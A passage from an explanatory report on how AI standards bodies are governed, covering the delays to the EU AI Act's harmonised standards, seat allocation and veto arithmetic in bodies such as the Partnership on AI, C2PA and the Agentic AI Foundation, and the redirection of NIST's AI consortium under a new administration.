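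The Commission's request was broad. It covered ten subjects, and for the first time harmonised standards had to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Commission also made the request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the experts started work without a settled legal text. That probably led to some rewriting, though there is no public record of how much.

The Commission also held the text to a strict checklist, which calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Committees often settle disagreements with vague wording, but the Commission could refuse to cite a vague standard. Its review in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Preventing vague compromises may well have improved the standards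 and delayed them, but that too is an inference.

**JTC 21 was short of experienced drafters.** It had more than 200 experts, but an officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. This is one anonymous estimate, but it fits the secretariat's remark about newcomers. It also fits a decision reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the consultation on the requested standards was over.

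The best-documented dispute over content was about whether Europe should use ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, for quality management. Some participants, including large technology companies, wanted to use it. Others objected that it dealt with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

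The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from the international standard where necessary. The Commission has agreed with the substance of the objection and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute caused a delay of more than a year, but no other public source confirms this. The quality management standard was still the first to appear, so the dispute does not explain why the others are even later.

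Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delay to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and the companies' incentives were mixed. If the Act's dates had held, companies would have had the same obligations without standards, but more difficulty showing that they met them. But missing standards were also a good argument for postponing the dates. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for 24 more months. A company that expected an extension had less reason to hurry, whether or not any company acted on that.

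According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 for deciding which systems count as high-risk. That was less than 11 weeks before the rules were originally due to start. The late guidelines help to explain why the EU postponed the rules, but they are a weak explanation for the late standards, because JTC 21 was working on what providers of high-risk systems have to do, not on which systems are high-risk.

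The European Parliament and Council have also told the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together.

### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who were described as involved, either by themselves or by others. It had found 143 by January 2025.

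| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The headline figure of 55 per cent includes both companies and consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each for Microsoft and IBM. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

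Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its count is limited because it could not confirm every person's membership and some members do not mention the committee online. It saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants looking for clients may be keener than civil servants to advertise such work. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts, the share from companies and consultancies could have been from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the 57 not in the count were.

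The Commission at first accepted that industry was in the majority, and defended this as natural for highly technical documents. It added that civil society had many more experts in JTC 21 than in committees for other safety laws. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, however, it cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

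The reply gives no response rate, and the full results are on a platform closed to the public. The two counts may also be compatible. If most consultants called themselves independent, companies would be a minority of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, at 38 per cent.

The number of experts who share a view matters in the working groups because the experts are supposed to reach consensus. One anonymous participant described apparent broad agreement among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. But companies do not lead every group. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group.

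WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that specialises in video, gives a more recent insider account. It joined JTC 21 in March 2026 through BSI, the British standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the 89 on BSI's AI committee. WITNESS has proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarking (marking AI-generated images so that others can detect them). It has also added ideas about recording where content comes from to the drafts on computer vision.

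WITNESS found the process open in principle, but company representatives far outnumbered other participants because few public interest groups could spare the time. WITNESS took part with its own aims, and its account does not establish how many of its proposals will remain in the final text. The account does show that an organisation can get a seat and submit text within a few months, at least if a national body admits it.

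Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that it held no record of the affiliations, and that releasing working documents would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026, finding no maladministration but suggesting ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

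### The emergency measures of October 2025

By autumn 2025 six drafts were so late that the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six drafts, and the working groups would then see them for information and final comments. A standard that received a positive vote in the public consultation (the Enquiry) would skip the second ballot (the Formal Vote).

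The second change makes it harder for an objector to get a draft amended. Suppose a national body supports a draft on cybersecurity but wants one test to be stricter. Under the usual procedure, it can vote yes, submit a comment and hope that the committee changes the test before the Formal Vote. Under the emergency procedure, the committee leaves comments from the Enquiry for the next version of the standard, so the national body has to reject the whole draft or accept the weaker test for now.

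The small drafting group was more controversial, because it took the writing away from the working groups, where civil society experts had been most active. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed departing from the usual consensus process. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone.

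The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but in October all except one were still in development, and WITNESS expects the rest by early 2027. The exception, EN 18286, seems to have followed the ordinary route, since its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed in June. Its release is therefore not evidence that the new procedure worked, though the drafts might have been even later without it.

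### The power the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements, in place of missing or inadequate standards. This kind of regulatory fallback can end a stalemate.

The Commission gave the committee little reason to expect common specifications. In February 2026, ten months after the first deadline, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to issue them. It valued the standards process because it reflected technical knowledge and agreement among those affected, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that this guidance would be non-binding and was partly meant to reduce pressure for further postponements.

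The reason may also have been partly practical, since the Commission would have needed people who could write detailed technical requirements for products as different as medical devices and hiring software, a task JTC 21 had struggled with. The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 with or without standards, which put pressure on companies to help finish the standards. The Omnibus in effect postponed those obligations because the standards were late. The new dates are fixed, so the pressure returns in 2027 if companies believe that the EU will not move them again.

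### A faster route for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote a Code of Practice for the companies that provide these models. More than 1,000 stakeholders were involved, according to Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

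The participants could comment on the text but not vote on it. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and the final Code in July 2025, three weeks before the Act's rules for these models began to apply. JTC 21 took more than three years after the Commission's request to publish its first standard.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Independent chairs |
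| Who can stop it | A blocking minority of national bodies | No participant, but companies can decline to sign |
| What it covers | High-risk systems, so far only quality management | Transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most capable models |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance once cited | Providers can rely on it, but without that presumption |

Companies and civil society groups complained about both the standards and the Code. Bitkom complained mainly that the standards were coming too slowly to be of practical use. Industry objected to the Code's content. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which criticised JTC 21 for secrecy and corporate dominance, thought the drafting of the Code was at least as friendly to industry. Model providers had workshops with the chairs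 that other participants could not attend, and no company had to follow the Code.

Independent drafting probably saved a good deal of time, because a company that disliked the text could not delay it. But the Code was also easier to write, because it concerned far fewer companies, the Act was already final when the chairs began, and the text carried no presumption of compliance, which left less to dispute. The drawback was that Meta could reject the finished Code, though it was still bound by the Act's obligations. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so their providers had no way to obtain the stronger presumption.

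## How are seats shared out, and how much power does a seat carry?

Companies and civil society groups could comment on the EU's Code of Practice but not vote on it, so in effect they all had advisory seats. Other AI bodies give some of their members a vote. A vote's power depends mainly on whether the member's group has enough votes to block a decision under the body's voting rule. Even a group with a veto may be unable to use it, for example if it cannot spare anyone to attend.

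### Ways to divide the seats

The simplest formula gives each group the same number of seats, so that developers, civil society and government would each have four on a board of 12. Another caps the share of seats any one interest can hold, such as the one-third limit in ANSI's traditional criteria for safety-related standards. A cap prevents one group from dominating but does not guarantee a place for anyone else. A board of four developers, four of their business customers and four consultants could meet the one-third limit without including any public interest groups.

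Some charters instead require a majority of independent members, as FINRA does for its board. Much then depends on how the charter defines independence, because a professor who has never worked for a developer may still receive research money from one, and a developer's former employee may still own its shares.

Seats can also go to the organisations that pay the highest membership fees. This raises money and gives votes to companies that will use the standard, but it excludes groups that cannot pay. A body may reserve all its votes for companies and put everyone else on an advisory council.

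Whether a formula gives a group a veto depends on the voting threshold. If a decision needs a share *t* of the votes, a group can block it alone by holding more than 1 − *t* of them. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking takes more than a third of the votes, so ANSI's one-third cap is the largest share a group can hold without having a veto when everyone votes. Under a three-quarters rule, a group with exactly a third of the seats could block a decision.

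### Twelve seats under four rules

Suppose a board has five developers, four civil society members and three government members, and all 12 vote.

| Rule | Developers (5) | Civil society (4) | Government (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (7 votes) | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |
| Two thirds (8 votes) | All five together can block | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |
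| Unanimity (12 votes) | Any one can block | Any one can block | Any one can block |
| Chamber majority | Any three can block | Any two can block | Any two can block |

If each group votes as a bloc, any two groups can pass a decision by simple majority over the objections of the third, so the three officials are as valuable an ally as the five developers. Under the two-thirds rule, civil society and government have only seven votes between them, so nothing passes without at least one developer. On this board, raising the threshold gives only the developers a veto, though it may look like a neutral request for broader agreement.

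Moving one seat from the developers to civil society would transfer that veto to civil society. Under a simple majority, the same change would make no difference, because any two groups would still have at least seven votes. Negotiators therefore cannot know how much power a single seat carries until they have settled the voting rule.

Apart from unanimity, a chamber majority, which requires a majority within each group, protects the smallest group best. On the 12-seat board, a draft would need the votes of at least three developers, three civil society members and two officials. That makes eight votes, the same number as under the two-thirds rule, but two officials, a sixth of the board, can stop a decision. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, uses chambers.

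But developers do not always agree. One whose model already passes a proposed test might support it because the test would burden its competitors. If one of the five developer members votes for the test, the other four cannot block it under the two-thirds rule, whereas three are enough to block it under a chamber majority. Developers that expect to disagree with each other therefore have a reason to prefer chambers.

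### Equal numbers at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit founded in 2016 that brings companies, civil society groups and academics together to write guidance on AI. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The first board had six company seats, for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and, in rotation, Google or DeepMind. The other six directors came from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

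An equal split between two groups gives each a veto even under simple majority, because the other group's six votes out of 12 are not a majority. But the veto works only if all six members of a group vote together, and the non-profit half has a wide range of interests. One group of six new directors announced by the Partnership on AI came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Brown University, Capital One, the Ford Foundation, Microsoft and the University of Pretoria. Only the ACLU is mainly a campaigning organisation. An equal split between companies and everyone else therefore does not give the companies' critics half the seats.

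Directors approve the Partnership's overall strategy but do not decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects. No director, whether from a company or a civil society group, can therefore use a board seat to suppress a recommendation or insist on a stronger one. Staff have more influence over the text. In 2020 staff wrote the Partnership's policy papers, and it rarely disclosed which members had contributed, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). This made it hard for outsiders to trace the influence of any company or charity.

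The Partnership takes money from companies and foundations. It treats its main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot tie to a project. That gives a donor less say over any one report, although the donor can still stop giving.

The founding companies have less control over the board than they once did. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later bylaw change that opened the company seats to firms that were not founders and set a planned board size of 18 directors. In 2026 the BBC's head of research and development succeeded an Apple director as chair.

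### Seats that members pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared software and protocols for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership terms link influence directly to payment.

| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Place on the governing board |
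|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for shared representation |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None promised |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no voting rights |

All eight Platinum places are taken, so even a wealthy charity could not buy one now. In January 2026 a Shopify executive joined the board to represent the Gold members. The following month another 18 companies paid a combined $3.6 million to become Gold members, and they had to share that representative. The board also appointed a technical committee, with one person from each Platinum member, to review proposals for new projects.

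Other Linux Foundation projects divide their seats in a similar way, but some leave more room for smaller members. FINOS supports open-source software in finance. Its charter (2024) initially limits the board to 22 seats and reserves at least seven of them for people who do not represent Platinum members. Gold members can elect up to five representatives.

Members without a board seat can still take part in the Agentic AI Foundation's work. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, describes seven working groups open to every level of membership, on subjects including security and regulation. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. Nalley is an Amazon Web Services director and chairs the board, so is not a neutral judge of the foundation's openness, but readers can check these facts.

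Paid seats may suit technical standards that the paying companies all want. Seven weeks after the Foundation's launch, OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint standard for displaying interactive tools inside a chat. Both had already contributed to the underlying technology, so the Foundation's structure does not fully explain the speed. It would be harder to get the paying companies to agree on a safety test that could delay their products, and the free members most likely to ask for one have no vote.

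The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is another body with paid tiers. It writes specifications for attaching a tamper-evident history to photographs, videos and other media, so that people can check where the media came from. Its charter comes from the Joint Development Foundation, which supplies standards projects with a ready-made legal structure. The version of the charter in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) sets annual fees of $35,000 for a Steering Member and $5,000 for a General Member, on top of Linux Foundation membership, while Contributors pay nothing.

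C2PA's Steering Members govern the project and give final approval to its specifications. An organization cannot become one just by paying, because that level is by invitation only (C2PA, 2025). C2PA's *Membership* lists 11 Steering Members: the BBC and ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. WITNESS, the human rights group that also works on the European standards, is a General Member. The Partnership on AI, which has equal representation itself, is one of several hundred Contributors.

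The committee tries to reach consensus, as judged by the chair. If it can't, a proposal needs approval from 75 per cent of active voting members. With all 11 active, that means nine votes, so any three members can block a proposal, but the BBC cannot do so alone. In a working group, General Members vote alongside Steering Members. If all 48 of these organisations joined the same group, a proposal would need 36 votes, and WITNESS would need 12 allies to block it. Even if WITNESS improved a draft, the Steering Committee could still decline to approve it.

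C2PA's charter also lets Steering Members demote another Steering Member to General Member by a 75 per cent vote, in which that member does not take part. They can use this rule to remove an obstructive company from the committee, but a lone critic would also have to consider the risk of being demoted.

### Appia's company members and planned advisory council

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, writes criteria for assessing whether AI systems meet existing standards and laws. If those standards stay vague, for example by calling for "appropriate" accuracy, whoever writes the criteria may in practice decide what is appropriate.

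Its 13 initial members are all companies. The Linux Foundation groups them as six businesses that use AI in fields such as industry and payments, four providers of models, platforms and computing (Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), two firms that assess AI systems, and one insurer. It plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society.

Appia has the same legal host as C2PA. If it gave each of its 13 members one vote and used C2PA's 75 per cent threshold, a decision would need ten votes, and four refusals would block it. The four providers could veto any criterion they all disliked. The two assessors and the insurer, which might want stricter criteria, would be one vote short of a veto, and the advisory board would have no vote.

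Clubic, a French technology site, objects that the EU's AI Act is meant to regulate some of the companies writing these specifications. It also sees a conflict of interest for the insurer, whose business depends on AI systems becoming insurable. But companies know how their systems work, and Appia intends to publish its specifications, so outsiders will be able to criticise them.

An advisory board could influence the text if it saw drafts before the members had settled them and could publish its advice. Research on companies' own consultations gives some reason for caution. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The documents recommended involving outsiders partly to share decision-making power, but the practitioners mostly gave commercial reasons,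 such as increasing a product's value to customers. The study also cites a review of 80 academic projects, most of which consulted people without letting them influence the core objectives. This evidence concerns the design of AI systems, not standards bodies, but in both cases the organisation that asks for advice can ignore it.

### What it takes to use a seat

A group with enough votes to win can still lose if some of its members are absent. Suppose the seven civil society and government members on the board of 12 want a strict test, the five developers oppose it, and a simple majority of those present decides. If everyone attends, the board adopts the test by seven votes to five. If two supporters are missing, the vote is tied and the proposal fails.

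If the developers always attend and each of the other seven attends 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the test passes in 96 per cent of cases. If the other seven each attend 80 per cent of the time, it passes in 58 per cent. That drop in attendance would barely show in a list of participants, but it could change the result of almost four votes in ten.

C2PA proposals need the votes of 75 per cent of all active members, so an active member that misses a ballot has the same effect as one that votes no. If two of the 11 Steering Members were absent, one refusal would defeat a proposal. A member is active if it has taken part in a meeting, ballot or other decision, or proposed a contribution, in the previous three months. An older C2PA charter from the Joint Development Foundation removed the vote of anyone who had missed more than half of the last four meetings, which was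 harder on organisations with few staff.

Staff time can cost more than the membership fee. The Do Not Track group held 105 conference calls. Associate membership in the Agentic AI Foundation is free, but its technical committee meets every two weeks. If the Foundation's seven working groups met as often, a non-profit would need to attend 208 meetings a year to follow everything. At two hours each, including reading, that would take about a quarter of one person's working time.

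The person filling a seat also needs technical knowledge. Someone who understands discrimination law may not notice that a change to a test's sample size has made discrimination harder to detect. Large companies can send an engineer and a lawyer, while a small charity may have to choose between them.

There is little public evidence on how attendance and influence differ between groups. Nalley reports strong attendance at the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups in their first week, but doesn't break it down by type of member. WITNESS's account of Europe's AI standards committee and Simcoe's study of the IETF both suggest that companies have an advantage, but neither measures influence directly.

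Whoever selects a group's representatives can change its position without changing its number of seats. Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation choose their own representatives, whereas C2PA's Steering Committee approves new project members and the Partnership on AI's board approves new partners. If a 12-seat board filled its own vacancies by simple majority, the five developers and two officials could choose every new civil society member. They would not need to pick an ally, since someone who disliked conflict might be enough. Letting civil society groups elect their own representatives avoids this problem, but the charter then has to specify which groups can vote, or companies could set up friendly organisations to vote.

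Members may also depend on the companies they are supposed to hold to account. A charity may receive grants from a developer, and an evaluator may need a developer's permission to test its model. In the dispute over the strict test, if one such civil society member voted with the developers, the seven-to-five win would become a tie. The charter could require members to declare their funding and exclude them from votes that directly affect a funder. But if most experts have some connection to industry, exclusion would deprive votes of expertise. In this dispute, excluding that one member would also reduce the majority for the test to six to five.

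### Leaving the Partnership on AI

A member that keeps losing can threaten to leave. The threat gives the member influence if the body needs the member's expertise, or needs the member's name to look credible. Two human rights organisations have carried out this threat and left bodies set up to influence technology companies.

Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI around 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable for harm to human rights. In its 2020 resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

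The letter also described a disagreement that more seats might not have resolved. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on its use, and its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors. Access Now concluded that members' views differed too much for the Partnership's publications to be useful to its campaigns. By then, more than half of the 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, but this majority did not give them control of the organisation's positions.

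Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also said that companies had made changes after work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies. Lyons may have been right about the pace of change, but the second example was the stronger evidence and readers could not check it.

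The Partnership carried on, and had 140 partners when it later set up a European advisory committee. It also enlarged its board, citing growth, independence and diversity in an announcement that did not mention Access Now. No public evidence connects the enlargement to Access Now.

Other members stayed. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all campaigned for bans on facial recognition while they belonged to the Partnership, so membership did not prevent them from publicly opposing its corporate members. Carol Rose, head of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, later chaired the board's nominations committee, which gave her real influence over who gets a seat. Outside pressure may still have done more than membership to limit facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police during the mass protests of June 2020, months before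 Access Now left.

### Leaving the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative began in 2008 as a forum where technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics could work out how to respond to government demands for censorship or user data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped negotiate its creation, resigned on 10 October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

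The disclosures had shown that the government was preventing companies from telling other members how it had interfered with their security, so EFF was no longer willing to sign joint statements. In its resignation letter (2013), EFF also doubted that audits of the companies, "no matter how independent", would reveal this interference. More seats or a stronger veto would not have helped, because EFF could not have known when to use them. A civil society member of an AI testing body would be in a similar position if it had to vote on a safety report whose most important evidence was redacted.

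Three weeks later, the Initiative supported a letter in which six technology companies, including four of its members, asked US senators for more transparency and surveillance reform. The Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) added that reforms should also protect people outside the United States. This addressed the cause of EFF's complaint, but it is not good evidence that the resignation worked, because the disclosures had put the companies under pressure anyway.

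The Initiative survived, and by early 2016 it was preparing to admit a group of telecommunications companies. That plan prompted New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights to leave as well. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, called the expansion premature because the Initiative lacked the resources, staff and governance structures it needed.

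### How a charter changes the effect of leaving

Resigning can make it easier for the remaining members to pass proposals that the departing members opposed. If all four civil society members left the 12-seat board, a two-thirds vote would need only six of the remaining eight members. The five developers would then need the support of one official to pass a proposal, instead of three allies.

A charter can prevent this with a quorum for each group. If a valid vote required at least two civil society members to be present, the same resignations would stop the board's work until someone filled the seats. Civil society could also block any vote by staying away. The rule would protect civil society only if it chose its own replacements, since a board that appointed them could restore the quorum with more agreeable people.

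Secrecy rules can limit what a departing member can explain. C2PA members need approval to disclose unpublished information from the project, and their existing obligations continue after they withdraw. A member that resigned over a weakened draft could say publicly that it disagreed, but might not be free to publish the draft as evidence.

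## What difference does it make whether government is a member, an overseer or absent?

Government's role affects who can change a body's purpose and who has to follow its decisions. An agency that convenes a body can redirect it after an election without a member vote. A government outside the body cannot do that, but it can refuse to use the body's work.

### Five roles a government can take

| Role | What the body gains | What it risks |
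|---|---|---|
| Convener, which invites the members and runs the work | Staff, a meeting place and a reason for rivals to attend | A new administration can change the agenda |
| Voting member | Officials' knowledge, and a possible ally for either side in a close vote | Companies may treat an official's vote as a promise about enforcement |
| Observer, which can comment but not vote | Early warning that a draft conflicts with the law | Officials can see a delay coming but cannot end it |
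| Overseer, which can overrule the body | Compliance from members that lose a vote | Members may lobby the overseer instead of compromising with each other |
| Customer, which buys products that meet the standard | Demand for the standard | The standard may suit the buyer better than the public |

One government can hold several of these roles at once. The European Commission was an observer at JTC 21's meetings, but it also requested the standards and decided whether to cite them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA without sitting on its board. US officials can vote in private standards bodies, though under Circular A-119 their participation does not mean their agency endorses the result. A company that wrote a standard alongside its regulator may still expect the regulator to accept it.

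### Who controls the NIST AI Consortium

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, convenes the consortium. The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited companies, universities and non-profits to help develop ways of measuring whether AI was safe and trustworthy. More than 600 organisations had applied by mid-January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

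The consortium started that February with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta (Shepardson, *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks*). NIST (2024) also lists Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. The evaluator METR and California's technology department joined too. Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not join.

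Civil society groups were members but were not guaranteed a share of the places. NIST screens applicants and selects among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, with no formula for balancing interests. Neither the founding notice nor NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, describes a board, a ballot or any other procedure for members to make decisions together.

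NIST sets the agenda. Its application page, updated in October 2026, states that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". Only members receive the complete list of activities. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) adds that NIST alone decides who joins any separate groups doing national security research.

The lack of a vote matters less because the consortium does not issue binding standards. One of its groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards bodies. A member that dislikes a zero draft can oppose it again in those bodies, under their voting rules. But whoever writes the first text has an advantage, and NIST decides which texts the consortium starts.

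### What the research agreements require

Members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use to work with outside organisations. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot give its partners money. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, data, models or products, or to help with infrastructure and meeting space.

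The agreement must also name every participant, including people who help only informally. If a charity's one AI specialist leaves, the replacement cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment, so a small member could miss several meetings.

The amended 2026 agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a few fixed sentences that describe the collaboration and say that NIST does not endorse products. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance before publishing them. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the agreed wording.

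Some of this is defensible, because companies would otherwise be tempted to advertise their membership as government approval. But a rule against claiming endorsement would have dealt with that problem. Under the wider restriction, a civil society group would also need NIST's permission to publish its reasons for thinking a test method is weak.

### How a change of administration redirected it

The founding notice described the project as serving the priorities in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked that order and issued another, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. NIST had created the consortium under its general legal powers, and no statute fixed the consortium's mission, so NIST could change it by publishing a new notice.

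Members of the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium first met in person in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented results on how organisations could voluntarily report their risk management, how to evaluate whether models help people misuse chemistry and biology, and how to strengthen safeguards against misuse. NIST expected to accept new applications in 2025.

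The AI Safety Institute, which housed the consortium, came under threat. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) covered reported staff cuts there and at NIST, its parent agency. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, its task had been to develop tests and guidelines for safe AI innovation. In March, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's focus areas: the adoption of AI in the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

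Testing continued despite the change of emphasis. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments, which a private body would struggle to arrange. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to fit the new administration's directives, so its separate contracts with them were no better protected from a change of government than the consortium was.

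On 29 May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name. It now wanted the consortium to promote American AI systems as well as measure AI. The notice by NIST (2026) cites Trump's order and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as grounds for the new scope. Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST announced that they must sign an amendment accepting the changes, but the formal notice said only that NIST "may" ask them to sign.

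NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, 20 months after the first in-person meeting. Its notice described the research as ongoing, so some work probably continued, but outsiders could see little of it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, because NIST did publish a summary of the 2024 meeting, but the summary does not record who argued for what.

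### The task groups before and after

The table pairs each of the five work areas of December 2024 with the closest of the six task groups announced in May 2026. The pairings are approximate because the subjects overlap.

| Work area in 2024 | Closest task group in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | The group supports a NIST programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts |
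| Synthetic content, such as AI-generated images | None | The subject no longer has its own group |
| Evaluations | Evaluation and Measurement Methods, and a group writing zero drafts on testing | Two groups cover the subject, one of them preparing standards |
| Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | The group studies attacks, misinformation and faulty reasoning for intelligence analysts |
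| Model safety and security | Chemical and Biological Security | NIST is restarting a group from the old consortium |
| None | Documentation Cards | The group writes templates for describing datasets and models |

Work on evaluation and biosecurity survived the change of administration fairly well. Work on synthetic content may have continued in another form, since PolicyRisk lists digital content authentication among the renamed consortium's focus areas.

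Government can influence an agenda as a customer, as BENGAL shows. NIST runs the group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the group's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Analysts need models that resist manipulation and do not leak secrets, as do many other users. But a group serving analysts has less reason to study, say, whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

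The expertise that NIST asks applicants to offer changed more than the task groups did. NIST listed 17 areas in its 2023 notice. By October 2026 it had dropped seven, including AI safety, fairness, responsible AI and red-teaming, and added one, security vulnerabilities. In the 2023 notice, NIST also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". On the 2026 page, it kept the rest of that sentence almost word for word but left out the promise.

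The same page now includes a request for help measuring "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the president told agencies in a September executive order to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The new wording shows how directly a presidential instruction affects a body that an agency runs, though it does not show that NIST is measuring anything different.

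### Could the members have stopped it?

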